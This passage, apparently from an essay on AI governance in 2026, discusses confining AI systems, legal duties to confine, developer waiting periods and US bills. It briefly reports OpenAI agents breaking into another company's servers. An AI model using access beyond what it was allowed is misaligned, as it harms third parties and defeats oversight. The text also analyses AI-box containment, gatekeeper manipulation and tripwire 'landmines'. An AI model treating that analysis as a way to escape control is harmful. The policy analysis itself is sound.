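To guard against manipulation, the proposal would give the people who talk to the system no means of letting it out. They would work in shifts, so that nobody spent too long with it, and be trained to recognise persuasion. The system would have to give dry answers and avoid certain subjects. Most of these precautions remove something that Yudkowsky's AI-box protocol guaranteed the AI player, such as a gatekeeper who has sole authority to let it out and has to keep talking. They would make manipulation harder, but they wouldn't help with a design whose danger nobody can see.

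How much time confinement gains depends on the competition. Suppose a company is four months ahead of everyone else and confines its new system. For those four months, nobody outside can use the system's abilities, and researchers can look for faults in it and warn others about them. After that, a rival has a similar system and decides for itself whether to confine it. Keeping the first system confined for longer gains no more time unless rivals also confine theirs or learn something from the company's research that changes what they do.

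In reply to the proposal, a reader who had once designed a box with many layers of protection said he thought most of his ideas would probably no longer work, now that models run in many separate chats and anyone can download open weights. He still had some hope for what he called landmines, which are secret words or puzzles that would stop an AI that came across them.

The proposer conceded that open weights would require regulation at some point, possibly international. But he didn't expect anyone to solve alignment thoroughly before 2030, so he thought containment was the best strategy available. Even if a confined superintelligence found some subtle way to influence the world, he argued, confining it would have gained valuable time.

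### A legal duty to confine

To deal with reluctant companies, the proposal would make confinement compulsory. Its author thought that because governments regulate nuclear power stations, whose accidents threaten a region, they should certainly regulate a technology that might threaten everyone. He considered it naive to hope that countless AI companies would adopt good safety standards out of benevolence.

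A legal duty to confine dangerous systems addresses the delegation argument more directly than a stronger box does, because a large fine or a prison sentence gives people a reason not to release them. It also reduces the competitive pressure to release them, because law-abiding rivals can't offer customers more by doing so.

All of this works only on actors the law covers. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous system this year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one release. A law that lowers the chance to 0.1% at nine of them, but doesn't apply to the tenth, reduces the total to about 3%. But the tenth laboratory is now the only one able to sell an unconfined system, which might tempt it to take more risks. If its own chance rises to 10%, the total rises to about 11%. The duty is a full answer to the argument only if it binds every actor able to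 run such a system, including those that become able to do so later.

Restricting AI research is harder than the comparison with nuclear power suggests, because AI projects are easier to conceal. In the 2018 discussion under the heading *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal*, one commenter raised this objection to a ban on AI research and added that voluntary compliance would let institutions that cared less about ethics take the lead. Another commenter thought a ban was politically impossible but would be effective if a government enacted and enforced it.

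Running an AI model is easier to hide than building a leading one, which takes large data centres. A duty to confine AI could therefore work reasonably well while only a few developers have the dangerous systems. Once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, inspectors would have to check every business and home with a powerful enough computer. An effective law would probably have to restrict the publication of weights as well.

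The law would also have to define which systems are dangerous enough to confine. A duty that covered every AI system would outlaw ChatGPT Agent and most of the other AI products people use. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised a proposal from OpenAI on similar grounds. The proposal explained in detail how federal rules would override state laws, but was much less specific about how to measure dangerous abilities, where to set thresholds, and who would assess the systems. Most of what the scheme needed did not yet exist, and policymakers would have to build much of it. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own framework, with a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. AI inspectors would ideally have to prevent the first serious accident, without the decades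 of crashes that aircraft inspectors can learn from.

### A wait before building the next model

Much of the debate in 2026 was about what developers should be free to do, whether or not they confined their AI systems. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom that made the risks worse.

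His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with a measure against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Models already help with this work, but people still direct it. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them. He therefore proposes that when a company trains a model much more capable than earlier ones, it must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

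The rule would make a developer wait before using a model in its own research on future systems, but it would not restrict other uses. A company could still connect the model to its customers' email on the first day. The wait limits the developer's delegation in the area where Amodei thinks the danger could grow fastest.

A fixed wait slows development more as development gets faster. Suppose a company can start on each new model only when the wait for the last one is over. If building a model takes 90 days, a 14-day wait reduces the number of new models from about four a year to three and a half. If AI shortens the work to 10 days, the same wait reduces the number from 36 to 15, and a 60-day wait reduces it to five. However fast the work becomes, a company that waits 60 days can't build more than about six models a year. In practice, the limit would be looser because older models could keep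 helping with research during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and they had fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

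The company has also made larger concessions. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. According to Constantin, more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

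The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If six more generations of models would take us to the point where nobody could stop AI from taking control, he writes, six such waits would give humanity 84 extra days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when the only safe choice is to stop. The longer wait would add between 360 and 540 days on the same assumptions, but Amodei will not adopt it unless he is assured that competitors will too. Häggström objects that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

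That disagreement is close to the argument from voluntary delegation. Amodei recommends that everyone wait at least 60 days, yet his own company waits 14. This suggests how much restraint a developer may give up when its rivals are under no obligation, even if it believes in the restraint. Häggström's reply is about what Anthropic ought to do, and following it wouldn't stop OpenAI or Google from carrying on. In a recent debate, he sides with those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, hoping that a dramatic step by one company would change what the others and the public are willing to do. Scott Alexander has argued against this, and Buterin is among those who have answered him.

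Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He hopes to influence other companies through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

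If this works, one cautious company can influence whether others release their systems, without any law. But Amodei is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the effect plausible and usually good, although job candidates might exaggerate how much a practice mattered. His larger objection is that a company must keep up with the leaders to lead by example, which encourages everyone else to go faster. He thinks even the safety practices at the "top" of this race are far from adequate.

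Others question whether a company should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A slower pace tends to benefit the company in the lead. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A waiting period may still be a good idea if the company proposing it has a selfish motive, but that motive is a good reason to have someone else decide how long the wait should be.

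Microsoft's draft code of conduct is meant to influence what a model does with access it already has. It ranks human control above completing a task. An agent that needed a password nobody had given it, for instance, should report that it couldn't finish. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into another company's servers. If models followed the code, people could delegate just as much with less risk. But getting models to behave as people intend is the alignment problem that confinement was supposed to make less urgent. The code is also still a draft, and it would cover only Microsoft's models.

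### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Their main differences are these:

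| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

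All three bills would take the final decision about some releases away from the developer. A company would no longer be able to release a model just because it was convinced the model was harmless. This matters because confinement does least to prevent releases that result from mistaken confidence. A second opinion helps most if the evaluators use different tests and AI models from the developer's.

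The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company deploys a model internally. A developer's newest system may be most dangerous before any customer has seen it, when the company's own engineers are giving it access to their code and computers. The bill is the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let a federal agency require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

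The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would restrain established firms more than startups, which have less to lose. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, because developers' incentives would still differ from the public's. Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to liability.

Small developers could be a problem for other kinds of regulation too. The original FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in July, based its requirements on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor as saying that the bill focused only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork and makes sense while only large companies can build dangerous systems.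 As costs fall, a small company could build a model as capable as those that once put large companies under the strictest rules. The thresholds would then have to depend on what a model can do, which is harder to measure than the size of its developer.

American law also has limited power over developers in other countries. An American regulator could restrict how American companies use a Chinese model, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing one. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This approach may allow time to reach an agreement, but it doesn't bind every capable actor.

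Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models remain about four months behind the best private ones, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as today's best more than a year before those measures begin.

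None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. Only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties, with one Republican backer. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those earlier bills had reached a vote of the full House. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The White House has moved faster, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
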